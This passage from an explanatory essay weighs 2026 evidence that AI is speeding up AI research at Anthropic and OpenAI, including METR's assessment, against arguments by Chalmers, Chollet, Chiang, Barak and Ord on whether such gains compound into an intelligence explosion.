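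Anthropic derived the figures from internal messages and other work records, and used its own models to rate the work. Those models may overrate work done by similar models. A constant bias would not explain the rise since February, but a change in the kinds of work people recorded might explain part of it.

### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

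### The pace of improvement at Anthropic

If AI helps to build AI, better models should arrive sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. Two months later, METR reached a more dramatic conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff.

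METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimates vary with the models and the method.

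| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores and its unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
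| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR's finding is therefore closer to Anthropic's September statement than the headlines suggest, though the uncertainty range includes a true doubling.

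The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate overall progress. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look better. Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal by saying that the details would give others a roadmap for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

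Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

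### Who supplies the goals

Anthropic says that people supply the goal and Claude increasingly works out the method. People also decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In making these decisions they choose the evaluators, and benjayk could point to these people as the outside source that software keeps needing.

But what people supply has changed quickly. In 2023, engineers at Anthropic asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied them into their programs. By 2026, they were delegating hours of work to agents, which had to find the method themselves. In between, companies trained new models on more data with more computation and better procedures, but added no non-algorithmic ingredient. Work that had needed human ingenuity no longer did. The improvement from 51% to 64% on the detours suggests that the same change is beginning in research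 judgement.

People also keep some decisions for themselves for reasons unrelated to ability. A company's managers decide what it should build because they are responsible for it, and they would still decide if all their staff were cleverer than them. AL5 requires a system to put its own work into use without human involvement, and a cautious company might forbid that even if the system were capable of it. The lack of any work at AL5 is therefore poor evidence that people have a faculty no program could have.

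None of this proves that AI systems' research judgement will improve as their coding has. Anthropic accepts that it is unclear whether current training methods can produce good research judgement, and that it might take the kind of new idea that comes along only every few years. If models stopped improving at choosing problems, the weak reading of "intelligence is not an algorithm" would look even more plausible. The strong reading would still need an argument that every other kind of program must fail too.

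### Extendible methods

Software can do most of the work of building better software without setting off an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers distinguishes the two in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce something more intelligent. Training a neural network is extendible because engineers can enlarge the network, add data or improve the learning procedure, while ordinary human reproduction is not, since parents can't choose to have a child twice as intelligent as themselves. If an extendible method produces a system as intelligent as its makers, they can probably soon improve the method to produce one that surpasses them.

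Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion also requires his proportionality thesis, that the ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion to intelligence. An extendible method does not guarantee this. Engineers might get a 10% better model each time they doubled its computation, but the better model might make them only slightly quicker at finding the next improvement. The models would keep improving as long as someone kept buying more computers, but this might not lead to an explosion.

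### Chollet, Chiang and Barak

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that gains would not compound. He wrote that a mind's abilities depend on its surroundings, and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in culture and tools. He concluded that a brilliant AI could not redesign itself alone, just as no brilliant person has. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries produce better instruments for making discoveries. Yet in his view science progresses at a roughly steady rate despite exponential growth in the number of scientists, because problems get harder and large groups are difficult to coordinate.

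Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, agrees that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people changed history. But he thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and physics helps engineers build better computers. He thinks a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one, though he expects the acceleration to come from better tools and understanding, without anyone having to simulate people.

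Part of this disagreement is about units. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly linearly. Because ratings are logarithmic, each fixed rise multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so those odds have grown roughly exponentially. Similarly, Chollet and Barak could agree on every discovery in physics and still disagree about whether physics had accelerated.

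The writer Ted Chiang raised a different objection in his *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He saw no reason to think that being intelligent enables anyone to make a more intelligent mind. Like Yampolskiy, he used the example of an optimising compiler, which soon stops improving when applied to its own code. He argued that people become more capable over time as a civilisation, because many individuals invent tools such as better notation and pass them on.

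This is a good objection to the idea of a single AI rewriting itself in isolation, but it has less force against what AI companies are doing. Mint reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, alongside human staff and with access to earlier results. They resemble Chiang's civilisation more than his lone genius. Whether their gains compound depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

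### Conditions for runaway growth

Ord considers an AI system whose capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to Aᵖ. If p is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If p equals 1, as the proportionality thesis requires, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time, which Ord calls singular growth. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows at the rate A², then A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. He doesn't expect any real capability to become infinite, but such a curve might describe part of a real process well.

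Economists have proposed a way to find p. In their models, the rate of new discoveries is proportional to L^λ × A^φ, where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is also below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress is then slower than exponential.

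Davidson and colleagues, whose work Ord discusses, consider AI systems that do the research themselves. Let A now measure how efficiently these systems use computing power. With a fixed number of computers, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers they can run, so L is proportional to A and p becomes λ + φ. If λ is 0.7 and φ is 0.5, then p is 1.2 and growth is faster than exponential. If φ is only 0.1, p is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. The outcome depends on λ and φ, which nobody has measured precisely for AI research. Ord also notes that the model describes an increase in the amount of AI labour, not in the intelligence of the AI.

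These equations assume that every gain feeds back instantly, but a new model takes weeks or months to design and train. Ord's own contribution is to account for the time each trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Suppose a generation takes three months and each new system's capability is the square of the last one's. Starting from 2, capability goes to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after a year. Capability grows faster than any exponential, but it is still finite after any number of years.

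Singular growth therefore requires generations to get shorter as well. Ord proves that it happens exactly when capability grows without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total. In an example from Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers, and therefore their own speed, in two years. The next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on, for a total of 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. But if the generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, their total grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite in finite time.

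Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero, because making chips and training models both take time. He concludes that growth could well be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. Generation times at Anthropic are already fairly short. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, although engineers probably began work on each before the previous one was ready to help.

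### Whether gains compound yet

Feedback is self-sustaining when each gain leads to another at least as large without outside help. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the feedback from AI into AI research had not reached that point. By their account, AI was speeding up the research, but the effect would fade without outside help.

METR's later finding does not contradict this. A company that doubles its pace and then holds it makes two years of progress, at the old pace, every year. Compounding would require the pace to keep rising, to three or four times the old one. An index that grows at one rate before October 2025 and at another afterwards shows only one change, which is consistent with both a one-time speedup and compounding.

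Cotra writes that if the acceleration did compound, a simple extrapolation would give superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR found no significant limits on algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the possible limits changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident about them. Amdahl's law is another reason for caution, because the human share of the work accounts for more of the delay as everything else gets faster.

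Later measurements could distinguish between the two possibilities. If feedback is compounding, the pace should rise again with each generation of models, by more than growth in staff and computing power can explain. That growth has to be accounted for because a company that keeps adding people and computers can keep improving its models even if the feedback would die out on its own.
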